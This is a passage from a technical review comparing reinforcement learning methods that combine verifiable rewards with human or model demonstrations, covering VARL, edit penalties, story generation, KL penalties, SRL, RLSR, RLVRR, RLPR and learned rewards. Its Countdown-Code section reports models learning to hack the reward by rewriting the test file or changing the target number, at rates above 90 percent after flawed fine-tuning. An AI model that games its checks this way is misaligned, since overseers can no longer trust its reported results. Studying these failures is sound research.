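Both rules rank the patches in the same order, but the gaps differ. When the rewards are added, the broken patch gets almost three quarters of the working rewrite's reward. Multiplying them leaves the broken patch with nothing, but the working rewrite gets only slightly more. VARL subtracts the group's average reward and doesn't divide by the spread, so with multiplied rewards the three advantages are +0.5, −0.2 and −0.3. Training then discourages the rewrite even though it works, because a higher-scoring patch raises the group's average above the rewrite's reward.

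A rewrite still gets a positive advantage if nothing in its group is better. If it is the only passing patch in a group of eight, its advantage is 0.1 − 0.0125, or about +0.09, compared with +0.875 under plain RLVR without the division. VARL may therefore be slow to learn to produce correct answers while those answers still look unlike human ones.

Adding rewards together is risky when one is much easier to earn. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, combined a reward for correct answers with one for short answers. They prove for a simplified model that if the combining rule treats both rewards equally, GRPO ends up favoring whatever more reliably earns the easier one, regardless of where training starts. In their experiments, Qwen3-4B solved 22.0 percent of problems within four attempts when they added the rewards, and 58.1 percent when they gave the brevity reward only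 for correct answers. In bug fixing, a model could easily earn a reward for resembling human work by returning the buggy program with a trivial change, since that looks a lot like a human's small patch.

Unlike VARL, the rule that Li and colleagues recommend adds a bonus to the full reward for a correct answer. With a bonus equal to the discriminator's score, the three patches would receive 1.8, 1.1 and 0. VARL in effect starts from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and subtracts $1-D$. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows more generally that when the verifier returns 0 or 1, multiplying its output by a score is the same as applying a penalty only to correct answers. The choice between a bonus and a penalty matters most when the verifier is unreliable, as in the Countdown experiment below.

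### Choosing what the discriminator compares

A discriminator can use any difference between human and model text to tell them apart, including irrelevant ones. The feature map therefore excludes the reasoning trace, which only the model's responses have, so the policy can reason in whatever way helps it pass the verifier.

For stories, Damani and colleagues go further and give the discriminator descriptions instead of the text. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite writes a short description of each story under five headings, covering plot, characters, coherence, style, and engagement and originality. The discriminator then compares descriptions of human stories with descriptions of the policy's stories. When it received the full stories instead, it relied heavily on their length. The policy then varied widely in response length during training and earned lower rewards from the verifier.

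A feature map also limits what the policy can learn from people. The descriptions contain at most three sentences about style, so they can record that a story is dark or wordy but not the rhythm of its sentences. VARL doesn't push the policy to match people on qualities that the description leaves out. Someone still has to decide which qualities matter, although they don't have to specify a good value for each.

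### Resemblance as a number

A small example shows what the policy earns by resembling people. Suppose the discriminator only learns whether an edit is small or large. Let $\rho(z)$ be the share of human fixes with feature $z$, and $\pi_+(z)$ the share of the policy's correct fixes with that feature. If the discriminator trains on equal numbers of each, its best possible estimate is

$$D^*(z) = \frac{\rho(z)}{\rho(z)+\pi_+(z)}$$

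If people make small edits 90 percent of the time and the policy does so 20 percent of the time, the discriminator gives a small edit a score of 0.9/(0.9 + 0.2) = 0.82 and a large one 0.1/(0.1 + 0.8) = 0.11. The policy's correct fixes average 0.2 × 0.82 + 0.8 × 0.11, or about 0.25. If the policy matches people exactly, every fix scores 0.5, because the discriminator has no way to tell the two apart.

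In general, with $\alpha$ for the share of responses that pass the verifier, the average reward on a prompt is

$$\alpha\left(\frac12 - \frac14\,\Delta\right), \qquad \Delta = \sum_z \frac{\big(\rho(z)-\pi_+(z)\big)^2}{\rho(z)+\pi_+(z)}$$

Here $\Delta$ is the Vincze–Le Cam divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 2 when they do not overlap. In the example it is 0.99, which gives 0.25 again.

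Under this formula, VARL can preserve variety. Suppose training overshoots and the policy makes small edits 98 percent of the time. A small edit now scores only 0.9/1.88 = 0.48, while a large one scores 0.1/0.12 = 0.83, so the reward favors large edits until the policy's shares match the human shares again. A fixed bonus for small edits would continue to favor small edits even after the overshoot.

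Under this formula, VARL can also trade correctness for resemblance. Damani and colleagues say that multiplying the two makes correctness the primary objective, and a wrong answer does earn nothing. But a policy that always passes with a resemblance of 0.25 earns the same average reward as one that passes half the time and matches people perfectly. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether VARL reduces accuracy.

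The factorization into two terms holds only if $\pi_+$ covers the features of correct responses alone, a condition the paper's proof doesn't spell out. Suppose small edits make up 20 percent of the policy's fixes and pass 30 percent of the time, while large edits pass 80 percent of the time. Then 70 percent of all fixes pass, and small edits make up only 9 percent of the correct ones. The average reward is 0.7 × 0.17 = 0.12, but using the features of all responses would give 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.18. The training procedure avoids this problem because the discriminator trains only on responses that pass the verifier.

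Other ways of turning the discriminator's estimate into a reward correspond to other measures of distance. The log-odds, $\log\frac{D}{1-D}$, lead to the KL divergence, but a working rewrite with a score of 0.1 would then receive a reward of −2.2, less than a broken patch. Two other options never go negative but have no upper limit. At a score of 0.99, they would give rewards of 4.6 and 9.9, so one response could dominate an update. VARL uses the plain probability because it stays between 0 and 1.

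### Keeping the discriminator from winning

The formula assumes an ideal discriminator, but in practice the discriminator and the policy are both imperfect and change at the same time. If the discriminator becomes too good, every passing response scores close to zero, and the scores differ too little for the policy to learn which responses are better. If the discriminator trains only on the latest rollouts, the policy may cycle between habits, returning to an old one once the discriminator no longer detects it.

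Damani and colleagues build the discriminator from the same kind of language model as the policy, with an added layer that outputs a single score. They train the discriminator alone for 20 steps before the policy starts to learn. After that, they update the discriminator only when its accuracy on the latest batch is below 80 percent. Half of its examples of model work are recent passing rollouts, and half are sampled at random from all passing rollouts so far.

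The policy trains with GRPO for one pass through the data, using 128 prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. Damani and colleagues acknowledge that these measures reduce but do not eliminate the instability of adversarial training. A developer also has to train a second large model and needs a human response to every training prompt.

### Bug fixing

The three experiments test different parts of the idea:

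| Task | Who wrote the demonstrations | What decides correctness | Training examples | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixing | Human programmers | Unit tests | 22,000 | 500 |
| Stories | Members of an online forum | A Gemini model comparing two stories | 25,000 | 200 |
| Countdown-Code | OpenAI's o4-mini | A test file that the policy can edit | 15,000 | 800 |

Bug fixing is the only task with both human demonstrations and a program that checks the result, so it is the most direct test of combining the two. The baselines were SFT, RLVR, and reinforcement learning with only the discriminator's score as the reward.

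VARL raised the share of correct fixes from about 50 to about 65 percent, the same as RLVR, while keeping the edits small. Models trained with RLVR often rewrote the whole program, although they were prompted not to. Models trained with SFT made small edits, but far fewer of their fixes were correct.

In one of the paper's examples, a buggy Python program stores the result of `.sort()`, which returns nothing, and uses `^` as if it meant "to the power of". The SFT model corrected only the second mistake. The RLVR model replaced the program with a new function, which was also wrong. The VARL model moved `.sort()` to its own line, replaced `^` with `**` and left the rest of the logic unchanged.

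The comparison is not quite fair to SFT, because the SFT model wrote code directly, while the RLVR and VARL models reasoned first. Reinforcement learning on this task also started without an SFT stage, so the experiment shows that VARL beats SFT alone and RLVR alone, but not how it compares with the usual SFT-then-RL pipeline.

### Penalizing large edits directly

For code, a developer can also include the size of an edit in the reward, without using a discriminator. *QiMeng-PRepair* (Ke, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with bugs that a model had inserted into working programs. The reward is 1 for a correct repair, minus a penalty that is larger for repairs that change more than the other correct repairs in the group. The penalty applies only when enough of the repairs in the group are correct. Calculating it requires the buggy program but no human fix.

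They tested Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on 164 Python programs with bugs introduced by hand. The last column counts a repair only if it also changes no more than the reference repair does.

| Training | Correct (%) | Correct with a minimal edit (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3 | 60.7 |
| GRPO, correctness only | 89.8 | 47.4 |
| GRPO with an edit penalty | 91.2 | 81.6 |

Rewarding correctness alone made the edits larger, and the penalty reversed that without lowering accuracy. *CROCODIL* (2026) is even closer to VARL's design. It multiplies a reward for passing the tests by a fixed measure of how similar the edited code is to the original.

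In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) had three experienced developers compare pairs of working repairs without knowing where they came from. In 95 percent of the pairs with a clear majority, the developers found the repair with the smaller edit easier to review. The strongest models also edit more than necessary. In one case, GPT-5.4 inserted 60 lines to fix a bug that needed a one-line change.

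Zhu and colleagues also compared SFT with reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The SFT model trained on minimal repairs, which a program generated by undoing bugs it had inserted. It fixed 93 percent of bugs of kinds seen in training but only 46 percent of new kinds. Reinforcement learning with a reward for passing the tests and a penalty for excess edits fixed 78 percent of the new kinds with very small edits. On real bugs in Java, a language absent from training, reinforcement learning also shrank the average repair from 52 to 35 changed tokens, while the success rate stayed at about 7 percent.

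Damani and colleagues did not compare VARL with an edit penalty, so their bug-fixing result doesn't show that a discriminator is worth the extra work for that task. A penalty favors the smallest working edit, while VARL trains the model toward the mix of small and large edits that people make. That mix might be better for bugs that need a larger repair, but it would also include people's unnecessary changes.

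### Stories

A discriminator should be more useful for fiction, where nobody has a formula for human-like tone or structure. Damani and colleagues trained a Llama model on highly rated stories that people wrote in response to Reddit prompts. Stories have no real verifier, so they used a Gemini model to choose the better of two stories instead. They evaluated the results with a different model, GPT-5.5.

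VARL raised the win rate from 2 to 22 percent. RLVR raised it slightly more, but its stories moved much further from human writing. More than half of RLVR's stories had an ominous tone, compared with about 10 percent of human ones, and about 30 percent were overwritten, compared with almost none from any other method. VARL's stories stayed varied and close to the human distribution on a set of 15 features, including genre, point of view and type of ending.

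SFT lowered the win rate and, more surprisingly, moved the stories' features further from those of human stories. Its stories looked human at first but became incoherent and repetitive, which is consistent with compounding errors in imitation. Training with the discriminator alone kept the stories human-like but improved the win rate only a little, so VARL needed the judge to improve quality as well as the discriminator to maintain the resemblance.

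The evidence of resemblance is partly circular, because the 15 measured features overlap with the descriptions that the discriminator trained on. Both cover tone, structure, wordiness and originality. VARL may well have matched human writing on those features but not on others. The evidence would be more convincing if readers had trouble telling VARL's stories from human ones.

The win rates should also be interpreted with care because language models are poor substitutes for human readers. In blind tests in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people rated human and model-written stories about equally on most qualities, while a language-model judge strongly favored the model-written ones. If GPT-5.5 has the same bias, it would give VARL lower scores for sounding human, and the small gap between RLVR and VARL could disappear or reverse with human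 judges.

*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* (2026), a survey, reports that model judges agree well with people when ranking whole systems, but only weakly to moderately on individual stories. GPT-5.5's comparison of training methods is therefore more trustworthy than the single-story verdicts used as the reward. Human experts don't agree closely about individual stories either. On one set of creativity tests, their agreement was 0.41, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

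### Countdown-Code and flawed demonstrations

The last experiment tests whether a discriminator can prevent reward hacking. It uses the Countdown-Code environment (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), in which the policy must combine a few numbers to reach a target. For example, given 2, 29 and 54 and a target of 56, the answer is 54/2 + 29. The policy writes its expression in one file and returns a second file containing the test, which it can change so that any expression passes.

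The test that the policy returns supplies the training reward, called the proxy reward. The researchers run the original test separately to get the true reward. They can count hacks exactly because a hack is a response that earns the proxy reward but not the true reward.

Khalifa and colleagues found that a few bad demonstrations can lead a model to hack during later reinforcement learning. They collected about 16,000 solutions from o4-mini and kept those that passed, as is common practice. About 1.2 percent of these were hacks, because o4-mini had sometimes edited the test when it couldn't find an answer. SFT on this data left the hacking rate near zero, so the SFT model looked safe. During reinforcement learning, however, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's hacking rate climbed to between 80 and 90 percent, and exceeded 96 percent in the final evaluation. Without SFT, the same model did not learn to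 hack.

The effect varied by model. Llama-3.1-8B's hacking rate stayed near zero even after SFT on the flawed data, while Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to hack from reinforcement learning alone, changing the target number to one it could reach. The 7-billion-parameter model, after SFT, instead overwrote the test, as o4-mini had done. Demonstrations can evidently teach a particular way of cheating as well as a tendency to cheat.

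Khalifa and colleagues trained smaller models on sets of 2,000 demonstrations with 5, 10 or 20 percent hacks, to separate the effect of the share of hacks from that of the amount of data. For Qwen2.5-3B, the hacking rate during reinforcement learning leveled off at about 19 percent with the 5 percent set and at roughly half with the other two. Hacking also carried over to a standard programming benchmark, where 38 percent of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's passing solutions exploited the visible tests after the full training on Countdown-Code, up from 3 percent before training.

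Damani and colleagues also used demonstrations from o4-mini, 10 percent of which were hacks, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on them before reinforcement learning. With RLVR, the model soon stopped solving the problems and edited the test instead. VARL raised true accuracy from about 20 to about 60 percent, close to the accuracy of a version trained directly on the true reward, and ended with a hacking rate of about 1 percent. SFT and the discriminator alone produced few hacks but hardly improved accuracy.

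VARL's hacking rate rose briefly around step 30 and then fell. Damani and colleagues suggest that once hacks became common, the discriminator learned to identify them as the policy's output, so they stopped earning a reward. The hacks would have been easy to identify because the discriminator's input consisted of the two files, and the changed test was plainly visible there.

The divergence formula doesn't fully explain the low final rate. One in ten demonstrations was a hack, so a policy that matched them perfectly would also hack in a tenth of its passing responses. If only 2 percent of the passing responses are hacks, an ideal discriminator would score a hack at 0.83 and an honest solution at 0.48, as in the earlier example of small and large edits. Training should then increase hacking again. The sample of older rollouts may have prevented this by still showing the discriminator hacks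 from step 30 labeled "model". Or the policy may have produced too few hacks for the reward to reinforce.

It also depended on most of the demonstrations being honest. If most had been hacks, the discriminator would have rewarded hacking. Because o4-mini wrote all the demonstrations, the experiment provides little evidence about human ones. It does show that a discriminator can learn a pattern of honest behavior from mostly good examples without anyone defining a hack.

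Simpler remedies may work just as well when hacks are this easy to define. Khalifa and colleagues removed the hacks from the demonstrations before SFT, then ran the same reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Hacking stayed near zero and true accuracy reached about 78 percent, the best result of any remedy they tried. Comparing the returned test file with the original would also catch every change to it. Clean demonstrations might not be enough for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned to hack without any demonstrations. Neither team tested them on that model.

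### Why multiplication mattered for hacking

Damani and colleagues repeated the bug-fixing and Countdown-Code experiments with added rewards. The bug-fixing results hardly changed. A small edit resembles human work and leaves most of a nearly correct program intact, so the two scores seldom conflict.

In Countdown-Code, added rewards worked much worse. Suppose the policy solves a problem honestly 20 percent of the time, and the discriminator gives an honest attempt 0.6 and a hack 0.05. The average rewards are then:

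| Rule | Honest attempt | Hack |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplied | 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Added | 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.80 | 1.05 |
| Bonus for passing answers only | 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32 | 1.05 |

Only multiplication can deny a hack the reward for correctness. A hack passes the verifier, so the other two rules give it at least that full reward, no matter how easily the discriminator detects it. The rule that Li and colleagues recommend keeps a model from pursuing an easier second reward at the expense of the one from a reliable verifier. But the verifier in Countdown-Code is unreliable, so it needs a second score that can cancel the first.

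Even multiplication favors the hack on problems that the policy solves less than about 8 percent of the time, which may be why hacking appeared at all. Multiplication could also do harm when the verifier is reliable, because a discriminator that wrongly gives an unusual but correct solution a score near zero removes almost all of its reward. That would be a serious drawback in mathematics, where developers may hope that reinforcement learning will find unfamiliar methods.

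### The KL penalty as a way to keep style

Damani and colleagues also tested the simpler combination, SFT followed by RLVR with a KL penalty, on stories and Countdown-Code, using penalty coefficients $\beta$ of 0, 0.001 and 0.01. In Countdown-Code, the hacking rate was above 96 percent at every setting. In stories, a stronger penalty kept the features closer to human ones but limited the gain in win rate. Even the strongest penalty left the stories further from human writing than VARL did.

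They attribute the failure to the penalty being applied to individual tokens, whereas style and honesty are properties of a whole response. A hacked answer can keep most of the SFT model's usual text and change only a few lines of the test, so its penalty stays small.

The effect of the KL penalty also depends on its coefficient, $\beta$. Suppose the SFT model hacks a problem 10 percent of the time and solves it honestly 20 percent of the time. A policy that always hacks has a KL divergence of −log 0.1 = 2.30 from the SFT model. A policy that always passes but keeps the original ratio of two honest solutions to every hack has a divergence of −log 0.3 = 1.20. At $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty favors the second policy by only 0.011, compared with a reward of 1 for passing. At $\beta = 0.3$, the difference would be 0.33. The experiment therefore rules out weak penalties but is less informative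 about strong ones.

Even a perfectly optimized policy would keep hacking in this example. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) points out that the best policy under a KL penalty reweights the reference model's probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$. All passing responses get the same weight, so they would stay in the same proportions as in the SFT model, and hacks would still make up a third of them. In practice, RLVR often settles on a narrower set of responses.

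The KL penalty's usefulness also depends on its reference model. In that experiment, SFT had moved the stories further from human writing, so the penalty kept the policy close to a model that imitated human writing poorly. The SFT stage was short, at one pass through the data and about 100 updates. A better SFT model might have made the pipeline more competitive with VARL.

Experiments with stronger penalties suggest that the results depend heavily on the task. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) tried penalty coefficients up to 0.3 on a half-billion-parameter model and compared them with replay, which keeps training the model on varied correct solutions it found earlier. On PantryPlan, where the starting model already gave varied answers, the strongest penalty preserved far more variety than replay and scored slightly higher on pass@8 (82.5 percent, against 79.7).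 On MathIR, the same penalty also preserved more variety, but pass@8 was only 20.7 percent, compared with 81.6 for replay.

A theoretical analysis, *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), similarly concludes that a KL penalty preserves variety and can help a model generalize if the reference model is already capable, though it reduces training accuracy. If the reference model is weak, the penalty can keep the policy from learning enough. A developer who wants to use a KL penalty to keep a human style therefore needs an SFT model that writes in that style and solves a fair share of the problems.

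## Other ways to turn demonstrations into rewards

VARL requires training a discriminator alongside the policy. A simpler option is to reward each response for its similarity to the demonstration for the same prompt. Some methods compare every step and others only the final answer. Researchers have also tried learning a reward from demonstrations without a verifier.

### Matching the expert step by step

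Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, split each demonstration into steps and train the model to propose them one at a time. Their method, SRL, shows the model the problem and the demonstration's earlier steps, much as the hint methods do. The model reasons privately, then writes the next step. A program compares this with the demonstrated step and gives the reward

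$$r = \frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the number of matching elements and $T$ is the total number in both texts. A response in the wrong format gets −1. To find matches, the program takes the longest run that the texts share and then searches to the left and right of it.

Suppose the demonstrated step in the divisibility problem is "So n+10 must divide 900". Counting words as the elements gives these rewards:

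| Proposed step | Matching words | Words in both texts | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therefore n+10 must divide 900 | 4 | 10 | 0.80 |
| So n+10 must divide 100 | 4 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 900 is a multiple of n+10 | 1 | 11 | 0.18 |

A wrong number lowers the score no more than a different opening word does, and a correct restatement scores very low. Comparing characters would be worse, since the step with the wrong number would score 0.96 and the first one 0.83.

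The reward ignores the model's private reasoning, so SRL could suit human solutions. Before proposing the identity with the unexplained 900, the model can try small cases and look for a nearby sum of cubes without having to match the human solution. Deng and colleagues did not test SRL on human solutions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote their mathematics demonstrations in numbered steps that a program could easily separate. They also found that SRL worked better when the prompt included the next step's title, which reveals part of the plan.

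SRL can learn from problems that the model never solves, because some proposed steps are closer to the expert's than others and so earn higher rewards. Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 hard problems and tested it on four mathematics benchmarks. The first column of scores is the paper's average, which includes noisier runs with a single answer per problem. The second column averages only the more reliable scores, which come from 32 samples per problem on AMC 2023, AIME 2024 and AIME 2025.

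| Training | Paper's average | Average from 32 samples |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 22.4 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's final solutions | 16.3 | 15.0 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 17.4 | 15.7 |
| RLVR | 24.5 | 23.5 |
| SRL | 27.6 | 23.9 |
| SRL, then RLVR | 28.3 | 24.7 |

SRL's lead over RLVR shrinks from 3.1 points to 0.4 in the second column. The paper's figure of 27.6 also seems too high, because the seven scores it lists for SRL average 26.9. The advantage over SFT is much clearer. SRL learned from a small set of difficult demonstrations that damaged the model when used for SFT, and RLVR then improved the SRL model slightly. But SFT on 1,000 solutions is a weak baseline, since SFT on 46,000 worked well in Limozin and colleagues' experiments.

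Dividing the solution into steps helped somewhat, since a model rewarded for the similarity of its whole solution at once averaged 25.9. Discarding prompts whose rewards were all nearly equal also helped. Without this filter, SRL averaged 24.7, about the same as the untrained model.

For software repair, the steps were commands from 5,000 recorded sessions in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet had fixed a bug. The trained 7-billion-parameter model resolved 14.8 percent of the problems in SWE-Bench Verified when it was told which files to edit, up from 5.8 percent before training. A model trained with SFT from the same starting point resolved 8.4 percent, but its developers had used different data, so the training method may not explain the whole gap.

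### Comparing the meaning of whole responses

Matching words penalizes paraphrase. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, avoid this with an encoder, a network that converts a text into a list of numbers called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings should get similar embeddings. If $E$ is the encoder, the reward for a response $y$ is the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of the demonstration:

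$$r(y) = \frac{E(y)\cdot E(y^*)}{\|E(y)\|\,\|E(y^*)\|}$$

The reward is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. A response that repeats a long passage gets −1.

Wang and colleagues trained on 100,000 examples from each of two collections, Tulu and Infinity. They call the responses human-labeled, but Tulu's SFT mixture also includes model-written ones. The table shows length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval with a small encoder of 33 million parameters.

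| Model and data | SFT | RLSR | SFT, then RLSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Tulu | 4.1 | 8.6 | 10.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Infinity | 14.9 | 11.2 | 24.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Tulu | 8.3 | 16.4 | 15.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Infinity | 21.0 | 26.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Tulu | 14.1 | 19.1 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, Infinity | 37.1 | 35.9 | 45.3 |

RLSR beat SFT in four of the six cases, and SFT followed by RLSR beat SFT alone in all six. However, the SFT scores may be too low, because Wang and colleagues ran SFT with OpenRLHF, and Limozin and colleagues later found that it averaged the loss incorrectly.

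Llama's results show why the SFT stage still matters. Training on Tulu raised its score on the instruction-following test IFEval from 18.0 to 58.4 with SFT, to only 20.6 with RLSR, and to 62.7 with both. Two responses can mean nearly the same thing even if one ignores a required format, so the RLSR reward does little to teach the format.

SFT can also damage abilities that RLSR preserves. Qwen2.5-7B scored 81.5 percent on GSM8K before training on Tulu, 73.5 after SFT and 83.2 after RLSR. SFT followed by RLSR gave 76.3, so RLSR recovered only part of the loss.

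### Keywords and checkable style

An embedding reduces the whole response to one comparison, and it is hard to tell what that comparison rewards. *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes the comparison explicit with a method called RLVRR, which extracts keywords and style features from a reference response and uses a program to check for them. GPT-4o-mini wrote the references, chose the keywords and wrote the checks.

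GPT-4o-mini first lists the $J$ key points that a good answer should cover, then picks keywords for each from the reference. Let $K_j^*$ be the sequence of keywords for point $j$ in the reference, and $K_j$ the sequence in the model's response. The content reward is

$$r_{\text{content}} = \frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{\text{len}\big(\text{LCS}(K_j^*,K_j)\big)}{\max\big(\text{len}(K_j^*),\,\text{len}(K_j)\big)}$$

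LCS is the longest common subsequence, the longest list of keywords that appears in the same order in both, with gaps allowed. The style reward is a weighted sum of checks $c_n$, such as whether the response has a suitable length or uses Markdown formatting:

$$r_{\text{style}} = \sum_n w_n\,c_n(y)$$

The total reward is the average of the two.

Suppose a reference explains the faulty loop with the keywords "range", "excludes" and "n + 1". A response that uses only the first and last gets a content reward of 2/3. One that repeats all three keywords three times gets 3/9, because only three of its nine keywords match in order. Simply rewarding the share of keywords present would give the repetitive response a reward of 1. Jiang and colleagues tried such a rule, and the model learned to write extremely long responses that covered more keywords. It averaged 17.8 on five instruction-following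 benchmarks, compared with 31.1 for the LCS version.

The next table gives the same average for two base models.

| Training | Examples | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 10,000 | 26.7 | 36.3 |
| SFT | 100,000 | 30.5 | 38.5 |
| Reinforcement learning with a reward model | 10,000 | 28.8 | 37.3 |
| RLVRR | 10,000 | 31.1 | 39.8 |

RLVRR beat SFT on ten times as many examples, though only by 0.6 and 1.3 points. On AlpacaEval 2, the 3-billion-parameter model scored higher with the larger SFT set (25.1) than with RLVRR (23.7). RLVRR used three references per prompt, and with only one, the smaller model's average fell slightly, to 30.7. The content reward contributed more than the style reward, since the average fell to 18.1 without the content reward and to 28.3 without the style reward.

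Jiang and colleagues also combined RLVRR with ordinary RLVR, using them on different prompts. Qwen2.5-3B trained on 10,000 mathematics problems with a verifier averaged 51.9 percent on six mathematics benchmarks and 22.6 on the instruction-following benchmarks. Replacing half of the problems with open-ended prompts scored by RLVRR left the mathematics average at 51.9 and raised the instruction-following average to 30.7. When a reward model scored the open-ended half instead, the averages were 50.4 and 28.2. Adding demonstration-based rewards evidently doesn't have to reduce mathematics accuracy, at least when each response receives only one of the two rewards.

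The responses also stayed about as varied as those from training with the reward model. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the keywords capture tone too, but that seems doubtful, because the same few short phrases could appear in a warm answer or a curt one.

### The probability of the reference answer

RLPR uses only the final answer of a demonstration and lets the policy act as its own judge. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, let the model write its reasoning $z$ and an answer, then replace the answer with the reference answer $y^*$. The reward is the average probability that the model gives to the tokens of $y^*$ after its own reasoning, minus the same average without any reasoning:

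$$\hat r = \text{clip}\big(r(z) - r(\varnothing),\,0,\,1\big), \qquad r(z) = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_t \pi_\theta(y^*_t \mid x, z, y^*_{<t})$$

If the model gives the answer 890 an average probability of 0.1 without reasoning and 0.9 after reasoning, the reward is 0.8. Subtracting the first probability avoids rewarding the reasoning for tokens the model would have guessed anyway.

Yu and colleagues average the token probabilities because multiplying them makes the reward too sensitive to one unlikely token. For example, probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 have a product of 0.0063 and an average of 0.54. Raising the first to 0.05 makes the product five times as large but raises the average only to 0.55. Accuracy on TheoremQA, a set of science problems, was 55.4 percent with the average as the reward and 33.5 percent with the product.

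The method is most useful where correct answers can take many forms. Yu and colleagues had people judge responses to 50 general questions, then tested how well a rule-based verifier separated the correct responses from the incorrect ones. The verifier scored 0.61, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and it rejected many correct answers because of their wording. RLPR's reward separated the responses much better. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 53.6 on seven benchmarks after RLPR training on 77,000 non-mathematical questions gathered from web pages, and 52.6 after RLVR with the rule-based verifier.

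On mathematics problems, where a rule-based verifier works well, Yu and colleagues added the advantages from the two rewards. This raised TheoremQA accuracy from 44.8 to 48.8 percent, while scores on Minerva differed by only a point. They argue that the probability reward helps by distinguishing among answers that the verifier scores the same. If the correct answer is 200, 199 is usually a better attempt than 1. The probability reward also gives the model something to learn from when every rollout fails, by favoring reasoning that makes the right answer more likely.

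The verifier also rejects wrong final answers that RLPR can reward. RLPR replaces the model's answer with the reference answer before scoring, so a response that reasons its way to the correct answer, 890, and then writes 980 still earns a high reward. Training then reinforces the 980 along with the reasoning.

*Reinforcement Learning with Conditional Expectation Reward* (Xiao, Xu and Cao, 2026) also uses the model as its own verifier and gives partial credit for partly correct answers. Such rewards may not work for long or open-ended demonstrations. In Jiang and colleagues' comparison, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 27.5 with RLPR's reward, hardly more than the 26.7 it averaged with SFT on the same number of examples.

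### Learning a reward without a verifier

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward under which the demonstrated behavior scores well. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) trains a critic to tell good reasoning from bad while training the policy to score well with the critic. The policy's responses count as good examples if they reach the same answer as the demonstration, which keeps the critic from merely recognizing the expert's style. The bad examples include expert solutions with planted errors.

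The table compares SFT, this method and reinforcement learning with a real verifier. The critic's reward here comes from its judgment at the end of each response.

| Task | Who wrote the demonstrations | Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | Learned reward | Verifier | Llama-3.1-8B, SFT | Learned reward | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | people | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| MMLU-Pro | models | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
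| MedReason | models, with checks by doctors | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |

Across all three models, the learned reward beat SFT in seven of nine cases and lost to the verifier in all nine, by 1.2 to 5.2 points. Its large gains over SFT were all on GSM8K, the only task with human demonstrations. This fits the finding that models learn poorly from imitating human solutions, and suggests that a learned reward can get more out of those solutions. Another possible explanation is that GSM8K answers are single numbers, so checking whether an answer agrees with the demonstration is close to verifying it.

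Without that check, a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 56 to 31 percent, and the reward tracked the format of a response more closely than its correctness. So although Fanconi and colleagues describe the method as needing no external verifier, it depends on a check that is very similar to one.

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method that doesn't check whether answers are correct. One model serves as both policy and critic. The critic reads the expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question, then either picks the one it judges to be the expert's or declares a tie. In the settings that did best on DeepMath, the mathematics collection with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, the critic gets a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0.55 for a tie, so it should declare a tie unless it is more than 55 percent sure. The policy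 gets 1 if the critic mistakes its answer for the expert's and 0.6 for a tie. Without ties, a policy that had matched the expert would get rewards of 1 and 0 at random, which would only add noise.

| Task and model size | SFT | RARO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 40.7 | 54.4 | 57.7 |
| DeepMath, 1.5 billion | 35.7 | 41.3 | 50.9 |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 42.3 | 57.5 | 66.2 |
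| Poetry, 7 billion (win rate against human poems) | 5.9 | 25.0 | no verifier |

Without the verifier, scores were only 3.3 points lower on Countdown, where the critic can check an answer with simple arithmetic, but 7 to 10 points lower on DeepMath, where checking an answer can be as hard as solving the problem. SFT was at a disadvantage because it trained on answers without reasoning. When the 7-billion-parameter model added reasoning to the expert answers, SFT on them reached 48.6 percent on DeepMath, still well below RARO.

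RARO can train a model to write poetry, which RLVR can't. RARO's poems beat the human-written demonstrations about four times as often as SFT's did. A model rewarded for the probability it assigned to the expert's poem won only 3.9 percent of the time. GPT-5 judged the poems, however, so human readers might not see the same improvement.

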